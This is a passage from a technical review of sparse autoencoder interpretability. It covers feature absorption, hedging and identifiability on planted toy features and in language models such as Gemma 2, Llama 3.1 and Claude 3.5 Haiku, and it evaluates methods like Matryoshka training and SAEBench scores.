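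Nesting would create a new difficulty for the Ising method, because it links the parent's latent directly to the circle's latents. The method could then put them all in one group and return a single three-dimensional shape instead of the parent and circle that the experimenter planted.

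## Whether the data single out the planted features

Every test so far counts an autoencoder as wrong when its latents differ from the planted features. This is fair only if no other set of features describes the data equally well, but in the nested version of the four-feature test, another set does.

### Two descriptions of the same inputs

Without the two unrelated features, an activation in that test takes only three values. It is 0 on 75% of inputs, $f_0$ on 20% and $f_0 + f_1$ on 5%. Two different generators produce exactly these inputs:

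| | Nested generator | Exclusive generator |
|---|---|---|
| First feature | Direction $f_0$, on 25% of inputs | Direction $f_0$, on 20% of inputs |
| Second feature | Direction $f_1$, on 5%, only with the first | Direction $f_0 + f_1$, on 5%, never with the first |

If a hierarchical generator and an exclusive generator produce the same activations, a method that sees only the activations must give the same answer for both, so it can be right about at most one. The fully absorbed latents are correct for the exclusive generator, since one fires on $f_0$ alone and the other on $f_0 + f_1$. An autoencoder that learned them would pass a test based on the exclusive generator but fail one based on the hierarchical generator.

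Choosing between the generators requires an assumption about features. If features are usually perpendicular, the nested description is better. If as few features as possible are active at once, the exclusive description is better, because it averages 0.25 active features instead of 0.30. The tied autoencoder effectively imposes the first assumption, and the L1 penalty imposes the second. Most people would say that the word "short" has the feature "starts with S", and would find "starts with S but isn't *short*" an odd feature, but they know this from spelling rather than from the activations.

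### What varying strengths add

If the parent and child have strengths $m_0$ and $m_1$ that vary independently over a wide range, inputs containing both, $m_0 f_0 + m_1 f_1$, fill the wedge between the two directions. The exclusive generator has only one direction for these inputs, so it can produce only a single ray, which breaks the tie. The tie returns if the child's strength is always a fixed multiple of the parent's, because the inputs then lie on one ray.

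Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the data single out the features under general conditions. They assume that each activation combines at most $K$ features, that small groups of feature directions never come close to cancelling, and that every set of $K$ features occurs together with strengths too varied to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary with the same number of features can reproduce every activation exactly with at most $K$ active latents. No dictionary of any size can do so with fewer than $K$, and a smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

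Nested features violate the assumption that every set occurs, because the child never appears without its parent. Some freedom therefore remains even when strengths vary. For any $\lambda \ge 0$,

$$m_0 f_0 + m_1 f_1 = (m_0 + \lambda m_1)\,f_0 + m_1\,(f_1 - \lambda f_0)$$

The two sides use different directions for the child, but each feature fires on the same inputs on both sides. So the data determine when the parent and child fire, but not the child's direction. Accordingly, Peng and colleagues' theorem for hierarchies guarantees recovery of the firing patterns only.

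Negative values of $\lambda$ give the absorption path, with $\delta = -\lambda$. They work only if $m_0 \ge \delta m_1$ on every input that contains both features, so absorption is impossible if the parent is sometimes very weak compared with its child. The same condition explains the partial absorption in the four-feature test.

An experimenter who knows that the planted strengths are independent can conclude that $\lambda = 0$, because for any other value the parent's activation $m_0 + \lambda m_1$ depends on the child's strength. A sparse autoencoder's loss does not require this independence.

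Other recovery theorems also have conditions that matter for nested features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, but a child feature always appears with its parent. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) handles an unknown number of features by identifying the smallest set that explains the data. That criterion would not distinguish the two descriptions of the three inputs above, because each has two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that it is poorly understood whether trained autoencoders learn dictionaries that meet such conditions.

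### What later layers read

Later layers of a real network use its activations, and how they use them is evidence that the activations alone do not provide. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes "features of the activations", which explain the activations' statistical structure, from "features of the model", which the network uses in its computations.

In the three-input example, a later neuron could read along $f_0$ and respond equally to the parent with and without the child, which fits the nested description. Another neuron could compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a \cdot (f_0 - f_1))$ and respond only when the parent appears without the child, which fits the exclusive description. We can tell from the weights which of these the network does. It might do both, and then neither description is the only right one.

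In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a commenter objects that one could notice compositional structure in the activations without looking at later layers. The researchers agree that they have no conclusive argument, but reply that the structure may be there without the model using it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) turns the idea into a method that learns features together with the weights that read and write them.

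Most planted tests have no later layers, only a generator, so they can't use this evidence. One early test did have an output layer.

### Composed features

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Evan Anders and three colleagues planted two sets of two features, $x_1, x_2$ and $y_1, y_2$. Each input contained one feature from each set, like an object with one colour and one shape, and all four pairs were equally common. A small network had to compress the four features into two dimensions and restore them. It put $x_1$ and $x_2$ at opposite ends of one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis.

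Anders and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the two-dimensional activations. Most latents pointed along the diagonals, so each represented a pair such as $x_2$ with $y_1$. When the two features active on an input always had equal strength, only one of five autoencoders found any of the planted directions. When the strengths varied independently between 0 and 1, the latents matched the diagonals even more closely. Penalising the cosines between decoder vectors didn't help, because the diagonals are as far apart as the planted directions are.

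A commenter objected that a plane has infinitely many perpendicular pairs of axes and that the autoencoder gets no information about which pair the experimenters chose, so finding four opposite directions looked to them like a success. Another commenter argued that the data favor the diagonals, partly because the principal components, the directions of greatest variance, lie there. This reason can't be right, since the variance is equal in every direction in both versions. But the commenter also correctly pointed out that the diagonals need less total activation.

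For exact reconstruction with decoder vectors of length 1, the average sums of activations are:

| Inputs | Planted directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with equal strengths | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Pairs with independent strengths | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 75% single features, 25% pairs with independent strengths | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In the first row, every input lies on one of the two diagonals, so the pairs are the simplest description. Anders conceded that the true features of these data were not the intended ones.

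In the second row, by contrast, the inputs fill a square evenly, and the two coordinates are independent only along the planted axes. The data therefore do contain information about those axes, contrary to the first objection, but the L1 penalty is slightly lower along the diagonals. That difference is too small to explain why the latents matched the diagonals more cleanly here than in the first version.

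In the third row, the planted directions have the lower penalty, assuming that the network stores the features as before. Their penalty is lower whenever more than about 22% of inputs contain only one feature. Autoencoders still often missed them, which suggests that training got stuck. Demian Till, whose earlier post prompted the experiment, commented that many of the autoencoders seemed not to reach the best solution even by their own loss.

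Anders agreed that other axes could generate the same data but thought that finding the wrong ones would be a problem in a language model. If latents represented "the" in context A, "the" in context B and so on, it would be unclear how to recover a feature for "the". A stronger reply is that the small network's output layer has one unit per planted feature, and each unit reads along that feature's direction. If the right features are the ones later layers use, the planted features are right in all three versions, even the first.

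### The debate over canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no single width of autoencoder yields a canonical set of units for a language model. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that cannot be broken into smaller parts.

One experiment tested whether autoencoders find a complete set of features by inserting latents from wider GPT-2 autoencoders into narrower ones. Adding latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the narrower autoencoder was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, so the narrower autoencoder had missed something. This is weak evidence against canonical units, because an autoencoder with too few latents would miss features even if a canonical set existed.

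Their evidence that latents can be divided is stronger. They trained a second autoencoder, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first. It had 2,304 latents, used about four for each decoder vector and explained 55% of the variance. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time.

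They attribute such latents to the sparsity penalty, which favors one latent per combination, as in the test with eight latents for four independent features. Three colours and three shapes need only six latents, one for each feature, but nine latents allow one for each pair, such as "blue square". The argument is strongest for features of constant strength, because a single latent stores its features in a fixed ratio. An absorbed child's decoder vector would also break down into parts, even though the planted features exist. The result shows that many latents are compounds, but does not show whether the network has a canonical set. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one exists and recommend choosing the width to suit the task.

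Peng and colleagues reply that if such features exist, wider autoencoders should keep the common ones and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the decoder vectors at a width of 4,096 had a match in every wider autoencoder. Some parents disappeared at intermediate widths and returned at large ones. When they let the narrower autoencoders use more latents per input, the parents no longer disappeared, which suggests that their L0 had been too low.

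But their threshold for a match was a cosine of 0.7, and a fully absorbed child's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.71 with its parent, so the test could count a compound as a match for one of its parts. Autoencoders with the same loss may also repeatedly find the same wrong answer, so stable results aren't necessarily correct.

Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers can directly check whether latents match concepts one-to-one only when they know the concepts. The result also depends on how finely they divide the concepts. Three latents for commas, full stops and question marks are redundant if researchers count punctuation as one concept, but correct if they count each mark separately.

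### A split hierarchy or a tiled circle

When several related latents replace one broad latent, they could be either children that have absorbed a parent or tiles on a continuous feature. Their decoder vectors should help distinguish the two cases.

Suppose eight children of equal strength have each absorbed the same parent, and all the planted directions are perpendicular. Each decoder vector is $(p + c_i)/\sqrt2$, where $p$ is the parent's direction and $c_i$ the child's. Any two of these vectors have a cosine similarity of 1/2. Eight tiles evenly spaced around a circle have cosines that fall with distance, from 0.71 for neighbours to −1 for opposite tiles.

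The contrast fades if the circle is off-centre, for example because a parent feature is present whenever the circle is and the tiles have absorbed its direction. If the circle has radius $r$ and its centre lies at a distance $h$ from zero, perpendicular to its plane, two tiles separated by an angle $\Delta$ have a cosine of

$$\frac{h^2 + r^2\cos\Delta}{h^2 + r^2}$$

| Steps apart | Absorbed siblings | Centred circle | Off-centre, $h = r$ | Off-centre, $h = 2r$ |
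|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.71 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −1 | 0 | 0.60 |

With $h = r$, the tiles' average cosine is 0.43, close to the siblings' 0.50, so an average would hardly separate the two cases. Subtracting the mean of the eight decoder vectors restores the difference. The tiles' cosines return to those of a centred circle, while every pair of siblings has a cosine of −1/7. Subtracting the mean requires knowing which latents belong together. A hierarchy alone can also produce graded cosines. If the children have children of their own and absorption is complete, two grandchildren have a cosine of 2/3 under the same child and 1/3 under different ones.

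Changing the autoencoder's width can also help distinguish siblings from tiles. Siblings have a cosine of 1/2 however many there are, but tiles move closer together as their number grows. On a centred circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 with eight tiles and 0.97 with 24. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) therefore expect cosines near 1 where many latents tile one manifold, but they note that duplicated latents would look the same. Siblings may move apart if a wider autoencoder recovers their parent separately. Peng and colleagues found that the median cosine between latents for two-letter word beginnings, such as "ab" and "ap", fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072.

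Decoder vectors can't show whether inputs fill the gaps between them. Eight separate points on a circle could produce the same eight vectors as a continuous circle. Firing patterns don't always show this either, because mutually exclusive child features would produce negative Ising couplings, and so would what Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. One has to look at the activations themselves, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays.

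Firing patterns also don't reliably show whether a hierarchy exists. The usual criterion is coverage, the share of a child latent's firings on which the parent's latent also fires. Unrelated latents can meet this criterion, as those for time words and political parties did, so Cao and colleagues added their condition on decoder vectors in May 2026. That condition is not enough alone either, because a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligned better with the direction for "Monday" than the time-word latent did.

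Cao and colleagues call coverage necessary. This holds for planted features but not for latents, because full absorption reduces coverage to zero.

The Tree SAE enforces coverage by letting a child's latent fire only when its assigned parent's latent fires. Each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, must also reconstruct the input. On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs found many more pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit autoencoders did, which is expected because Tree SAEs were designed around those conditions.

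This gate rules out the exclusive description for the three inputs at the start, but it would do so even if the exclusive generator had produced them. The two conditions also don't separate a hierarchy from a continuum. On an off-centre circle with $h = r$, the average input in a narrow tile has a cosine of about 0.71 with the parent's direction, the same as for one of the eight siblings. If the parent's latent fires all around the circle, every tile could count as its child.

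## Absorption in language models compared with the toy prediction

Unlike most planted tests, a language model has later layers that use its activations, and it also handles some concepts whose presence anyone can check. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues used one such concept, the first letter of a word, to look for absorption in real autoencoders. If the planted hierarchies are a good guide, five things should happen:

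- A latent for a general concept stops firing on some of its instances.
- The latents that fire instead contain the general concept's direction.
- Absorption increases as autoencoders become sparser and wider.
- Matryoshka training reduces it.
- Tying the encoder to the decoder removes it.

### Spelling as an answer key

Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma 2 2B the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and then asked it for the first letter of another, such as "dog". They recorded the activations at the position of that last word. Spelling makes a good test because the correct label for every word is certain, and Gemma does well at the task, so its activations must contain the answer. The hierarchy is also strict, since a given word always has the same first letter.

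For each letter, they trained a linear probe, whose weights also give a direction for that letter. They then searched the Gemma Scope autoencoders, an open collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, for the latent whose encoder vector was closest to each probe. Usually one or two latents stood out clearly, but in every autoencoder these latents classified letters worse than the probes did.

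The letter latents had high precision and low recall at low L0, and low precision and high recall at high L0. Low recall fits the toy model's prediction of holes, but a latent whose firing threshold is too high would also have low recall. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at which words a latent misses and what fires in its place.

### The missing S in "short"

An autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3, has a latent that appears to represent "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 of 0.81. In one example prompt, it fires on every S word except "short", where a latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead.

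The decoder vector of the "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, while the child's latent in the four-feature test had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. The lower value still matches what full absorption predicts, because the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the S latent. It therefore supplies about $5 \times 0.12 = 0.6$ units of the probe direction. The S latent, whose cosine with the probe is only about 0.6, normally supplies the same amount.

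Absorption even reduces total activation more when the cosine is small. Suppose the S latent normally fires at 1, and the "short" latent fires at 5 and includes the same amount of S. If the rest of its output is perpendicular to S, it has length $\sqrt{25-1} \approx 4.9$. Representing the two parts separately would take a total activation of 5.9, so absorption reduces the total by 0.9. The reduction was 0.59 in the four-feature test, where parent and child were equally strong.

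To test whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation, which sets one latent's activation to zero and measures the effect on the output. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. Ablating the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5.

The ablation might have removed the model's information about which word it was processing. A second ablation tested this by first removing the probe direction from the latent's decoder vector, so that it deleted everything the latent contributed except the S component. The effect disappeared. For this word, at least, later layers use the S direction even though the S latent is inactive. This supports the nested description over the exclusive one, which the activations alone could not do.

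### Counting absorption

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues define an absorption rate. For each letter they proceed as follows:

1. Find the latents that represent the letter. A second latent counts if adding it raises the F1 of a probe on the latents by more than 0.03, and so on for further latents.
2. Collect the words that the full probe classifies correctly but on which none of these latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
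3. Estimate the ablation effect of each active latent on those words.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words starting with the letter that the probe detects}}$$

The first step keeps harmless feature splitting from being counted as absorption. For example, one autoencoder had separate latents for words starting with capital L and lowercase l, and using both raised F1 by about 0.08.

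Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Their plots show that the rate rose as L0 fell and was higher at a width of about 65,000 than at 16,000, as the toy models predict, though rates varied widely between letters. Absorption also appeared in autoencoders they trained with an L1 penalty on early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and in TopK autoencoders they trained on the Llama model, so it isn't limited to Gemma or to one way of enforcing sparsity.

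The trend with width may not continue indefinitely, since the parents that Peng and colleagues saw disappear at intermediate widths returned at larger ones.

The absorption rate probably underestimates how often absorption occurs. It counts a case only when one absorbing latent dominates and none of the letter latents fire, so it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together, as well as partial absorption, in which the parent's latent still fires weakly.

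The absorption rate could also be too high. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would pass the cosine threshold about one time in nine, so the measure relies mainly on the ablation. But the rate omits the check that settled the case of "short", which left the S component in place. Some of the counted latents could therefore affect the model's output because they identify the word, not because they carry its first letter.

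The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model copies the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so ablating latents at the word's position no longer has much effect. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in later layers, and they suggest a version of the test that needs no ablation. It would ask whether latent $j$ supplies more than a chosen share $\tau$ of the activation's component along the probe direction $d_p$:

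$$\frac{z_j\,(w_j \cdot d_p)}{a \cdot d_p} > \tau$$

This version could also add up the shares of several latents and allow the letter latent to fire weakly, but it no longer provides evidence that the model uses the absorbed direction.

Holes could make edits to latents unreliable. Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and turned on the latent for another letter. With the best autoencoders, some words switched completely to the new letter while others did not change at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, because zeroing an already inactive latent has no effect, but there may be other causes. Editing also worked better in the narrower autoencoders, which had less absorption.

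### Nested training

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 latents had a latent that fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily". In this single chosen example, a hole appeared as the ordinary autoencoder got wider, and nested training avoided it at a much larger width.

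They then compared Matryoshka autoencoders with six other designs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each autoencoder had 65,536 latents. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka reduced absorption tenfold but explained two percentage points less of the variance than BatchTopK. At higher L0, replacing the model's activations with Matryoshka's reconstructions harmed its predictions no more than using BatchTopK's did. On 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or a person's profession, classifiers that used a selected latent did better with Matryoshka than with BatchTopK at every L0.

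Matryoshka's decoder vectors also shared less structure than BatchTopK's. Like Leask and colleagues, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder vectors of the first. At the largest width they tried, the second autoencoder explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka's vectors and 55% in BatchTopK's. This difference would be expected if fewer of Matryoshka's child latents contained their parents' directions, although other kinds of shared structure could also contribute.

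First letters are an easy case for the method because they are very common features, so their latents probably fall within the first nested size. The first-letter score is therefore weak evidence about rarer parent features, whose latents may be in the same block as their children's and so not be protected from absorption.

Absorption was worse with three nested sizes than with five, and slightly better with ten, which is the predicted direction. But the version with ten sizes was clearly worse at preserving the model's predictions, and its latents were less interpretable.

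Nested training should also increase hedging, because the early latents form a narrow autoencoder. In one variant, Bussmann and colleagues prevented the larger sizes from influencing how the earlier latents learned. Absorption fell further at low L0, but classification performance got worse. Hedging was strongest in the planted version of this variant, which could explain the worse performance, though Bussmann and colleagues did not measure hedging directly.

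In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an ordinary autoencoder for a language model, which had 8,192 latents, and continued training. The new latent represented code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute that links style sheets and other files to a page. This old latent had apparently included part of its child feature, the style-sheet code, which is the hedging that the planted test predicts for an autoencoder with too few latents.

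The same work trained ten autoencoders for each of several weightings of the nested sizes. The ratio of about 0.75 that improved several other scores still did well on absorption. Autoencoders trained on a language model can therefore do well on absorption with less pressure against it than the ordinary Matryoshka loss applies, but these scores don't show whether absorption and hedging cancel in individual latents, as they did in the toy model.

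### Tied weights

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used tied weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) because they expected the direction that detects a feature to match, or nearly match, the one that defines it. In untied autoencoders, the two directions can differ widely. A commenter under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* quotes a replication by Neel Nanda in which the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors was only 0.5. Absorption is only one possible cause of such a gap.

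Tied autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to absorb features, but chanind and Till give no absorption rate and don't compare them with untied ones at the same L0, so tying might have reduced the problem without removing it. They also use "absorption" loosely in this passage, for any latent that mixes features. They attribute the failure to the autoencoders having too few latents, which would make it hedging.

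The two explanations predict different firing patterns. A tied latent that hedges should fire on all the parent's instances, but with the wrong direction. A tied latent that fails to fire on some of those instances would contradict the toy result with planted features more directly. Measuring the absorption rate in tied and untied autoencoders of equal width and L0 would show which happens.

### How far to trust the scores

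The evidence for nested training comes largely from *SAEBench*. In May 2026, Chanin published an audit of six of its scores. Two of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), had seemed to favor Matryoshka SAEs strongly. SCR starts from a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male. It deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. TPP deletes the latents for one concept and checks whether only the classifier for that concept gets worse.

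Chanin first ran each score five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the random seed. The spread shows how large a difference between two autoencoders must be for a single run of each to establish it. He then built equivalents of the tests from planted features for his 35 autoencoders trained on SynthSAEBench-16k, and compared the resulting rankings with the autoencoders' true quality, measured by mean cosine.

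| Test | Score on Gemma | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with one latent | 0.72 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR, deleting 10 latents | 0.17 | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, deleting 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, deleting 10 latents | 0.03 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, deleting 500 latents | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.60 |

TPP with 10 latents, the standard setting, is nearly useless on this evidence because the noise is larger than the score. SCR with 10 latents looks better, but it ranked an autoencoder built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On variants of the planted data, its correlation with quality ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. This may explain why SCR and TPP disagreed about the best weighting of nested sizes in *Feature Hedging*. The most reliable score was a version of the classification test that used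 113 data sets instead of 5, for which a difference of 0.008 is enough to be meaningful.

The audit also followed autoencoders through training on Gemma 2 2B. With 500 deleted latents, both SCR and TPP fell during training, which Chanin treats as a sign that the scores are faulty. This evidence is weaker than the comparison using planted features, because the falling scores may be accurate. In the four-feature test, the loss favors absorption over the correct answer, so further training can make latents worse. With 10 deleted latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK autoencoders but for neither of the Matryoshka ones, the pattern that growing absorption would produce. The results with planted features are still enough reason to distrust SCR.

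Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three seeds each. The differences between variants clearly exceeded the noise on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Such noise could have produced the slight improvement in absorption with ten nested sizes.

Chanin, who had implemented the absorption score for *SAEBench* with Demian Till, did not audit it, because it measures one failure rather than overall quality. Its noise and accuracy are therefore unknown, but the difference between 0.49 and 0.05 is about five times the largest threshold in the table. In the original version of the score, sampling 200 missed words per letter adds an error of at most about 0.01 to an average over 26 letters. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the main Matryoshka result, but confirming a difference of a few hundredths would take several training runs.

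Planted data could help test the absorption score's accuracy. The version without ablation needs only a parent direction, which the planted features supply, so one could check whether it ranks autoencoders by their true absorption. The existing quality scores cannot replace the absorption score. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder vectors among its latents, the classification and automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Such scores can detect that a parent latent fails to fire when it should, but not that its children's decoder vectors contain the parent's direction.

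### Which predictions held

| Prediction | Result on language models |
|---|---|
| Holes in the parent's latent | Held in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested |
| Parent's direction inside child latents | Held for "short", with causal evidence; less certain for each case in the overall rate |
| More absorption at lower L0 | Held |
| More absorption at greater width | Held from 16,000 to 65,000 latents; may reverse at larger widths or higher L0 |
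| Less absorption with nested training | Held for first letters; untested for rare parents |
| More hedging with nested training | Held in part, on indirect evidence |
| No absorption with tied weights | Not confirmed; the one trial described here found similar failures but gave no rate |
| Partial absorption when strengths vary | Untested by the absorption rate, which counts only silent latents |

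## Continuous features in language models compared with the toy prediction

The planted tests support a less uniform prediction for continuous features than for nested ones. On hollow spheres, autoencoders kept gaining from extra latents and tiled the surface. When the radius varied, the gains stopped at about two latents per dimension, which suggests capture. In mixtures of shapes, the outcome depended on $k$. The difference matters for real autoencoders because tiling can use up latents that would otherwise represent rarer features, and because anyone who reads a tiled feature one latent at a time sees only fragments of it.

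### Days, years and temperatures in Llama

After their planted mixture, Bhalla and colleagues ran a test on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. They trained autoencoders of five designs (L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on activations from layer 19, using 500 million tokens of general text. The autoencoders had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and for most designs the L0 was 64, 128 or 256. The main analysis covers only autoencoders that explain more than 85% of the variance. Nine of the 25 they list fall just short of that threshold, so it is unclear how many the results include.

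To trace out a manifold, they collected texts that differed mainly in one variable and recorded the activation at the last token. For six of their nine variables, they made the texts by filling a sentence with different values. Four of these six were:

| Variable | Prompts | What the prompt contains | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 420 | A time and a day of the week | Circle |
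| Year | 199 | "The date is", then a year | Helix |
| Temperature | 150 | Degrees Fahrenheit outside today | Line |
| Colour | About 900 | A colour's hex code | Paraboloid |

They then picked latents one at a time, as in the planted test, and measured how much variance the chosen latents explained. Averaged over variables and designs, this share levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders dilute these manifolds instead of capturing them.

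Some of that overshoot would appear even if the latents captured the shape perfectly, because it can take two non-negative latents to cover one dimension. The target is also less clean than in the planted data, where the experimenters knew each shape's own contribution. In Llama that contribution is unknown, so the activations presumably have to be used instead, and they include anything else that differs between prompts. For example, hex codes differ in their digits as well as their colours.

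The cause of the dilution may also differ from the planted case, where it appeared when $k$ was too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated an L0 of 200 to 250 for a smaller model, which suggests that 64 or 128 is, if anything, too low for Llama. If a high $k$ caused the dilution, the groups of latents should shrink as $k$ falls from 256 to 64, but the published average doesn't show whether they do.

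The firing curves give more direct evidence of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the activations of each autoencoder's ten most relevant latents against the year. Each latent fired over limited stretches of years, rising and falling smoothly, and its stretches overlapped with those of other latents. Most autoencoders had some latents for the last digit of the year, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade.

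But a latent that fires on 1967, 1977 and 1987 doesn't cover one region of a timeline. A simpler explanation is that the latents represent individual tokens. Llama's tokenizer splits "1987" into "198" and "7", and the experimenters recorded the activation at the last token. A latent for the final digit may therefore just represent the current token, and a latent for the decade may represent the previous one. These are ordinary discrete features, and combining them takes far fewer latents than giving each year its own.

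Temperature is a better test because the prompt always ends in the same word. Goodfire describes a cold-weather latent that fires at one end of the range and an extreme-heat latent that fires at the other. This example doesn't establish tiling either. A line through the origin needs two latents with opposite directions, so capture would also produce a hot latent and a cold one. Latents that fire only at mild temperatures would be evidence of tiling.

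For the days of the week, the latents divided the surrounding space into one region per day. The shape of the regions depended on the autoencoder's design, with wedges for TopK and straight boundaries for L1. Four latents can capture a circle, but if the activations occupy only seven points, as Gupta and colleagues' results suggest, one latent per day is the sparsest code. However, Bhalla and colleagues found that the model's answers changed smoothly as they moved an activation from one day's centre to the next. This may be compatible with the rapid changes that Gupta and colleagues saw at an earlier layer, since a rapid change can still be smooth.

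### Different latents, similar shapes

If several tilings of a manifold are about equally good, different autoencoders should learn different individual latents but represent the same manifold overall. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by matching latents across autoencoders to minimize the total mismatch. The match was weak when they compared decoder vectors, only slightly better when they compared activations on random text, and strong when they compared activations on the prompts for a single manifold.

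This fits the idea that autoencoders preserve shapes better than they preserve latents. But restricting the comparison to one manifold makes agreement easier, because any two latents that respond to temperature have few ways to differ when only the temperature changes. Matching against latents from a randomly initialised autoencoder would show how much of the agreement occurs without training.

On planted shapes, the Ising couplings had done well at grouping the latents that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues also ran a small controlled test in Llama, comparing five measures of similarity between nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, as did a much simpler measure, how often one latent fires given that another does, while decoder cosines and correlations between activations did not. The test supports grouping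 latents by when they fire, but it doesn't show that the Ising couplings work better than the simpler measure.

They then ran the full Ising procedure on a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 64. It found separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they already knew about, and a new group for degrees of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They do not report how many groups had no clear meaning or how many known manifolds the procedure missed. They call this kind of recovery possible but unreliable, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

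### Ten latents for 150 positions

A manifold inside Claude gives a clearer case of tiling. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for latents whose average activation depended on this count. They used a crosscoder with 10 million latents, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

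They found ten such latents. Each fired over one range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widened as the count increased. Two or three were active at a time. The average activations for the 150 counts lay on a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. The ten latents together reproduced this curve closely, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors.

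Gurnee and colleagues also checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace containing the curve harmed predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, only within that subspace, changed where the model broke the line. This is stronger evidence than a picture of the activations because it shows that later layers use the count represented in this subspace.

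The latents' firing patterns distinguish tiling from capturing the subspace, but their number alone would not. Capturing a six-dimensional subspace with a pair of latents per dimension takes 12, more than the ten found, so tiling a bent curve does not always take more latents than capturing it. With paired axes, about six latents would fire at once, and many would fire on several separate stretches as the curve twisted back and forth. The ten latents instead fire in turn along the line.

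Dictionaries of different sizes learned latents with very similar ranges, so the larger ones did not tile the curve more finely. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence that the pathological scaling Michaud and colleagues feared does not occur here. The toy model would not have predicted it here anyway, because the concern is about manifolds with many intrinsic dimensions and the count has only one. On a circle, the excess activation is inversely proportional to the square of the number of latents, so going from 10 latents to 20 would reduce total activation by only about 2.5%.

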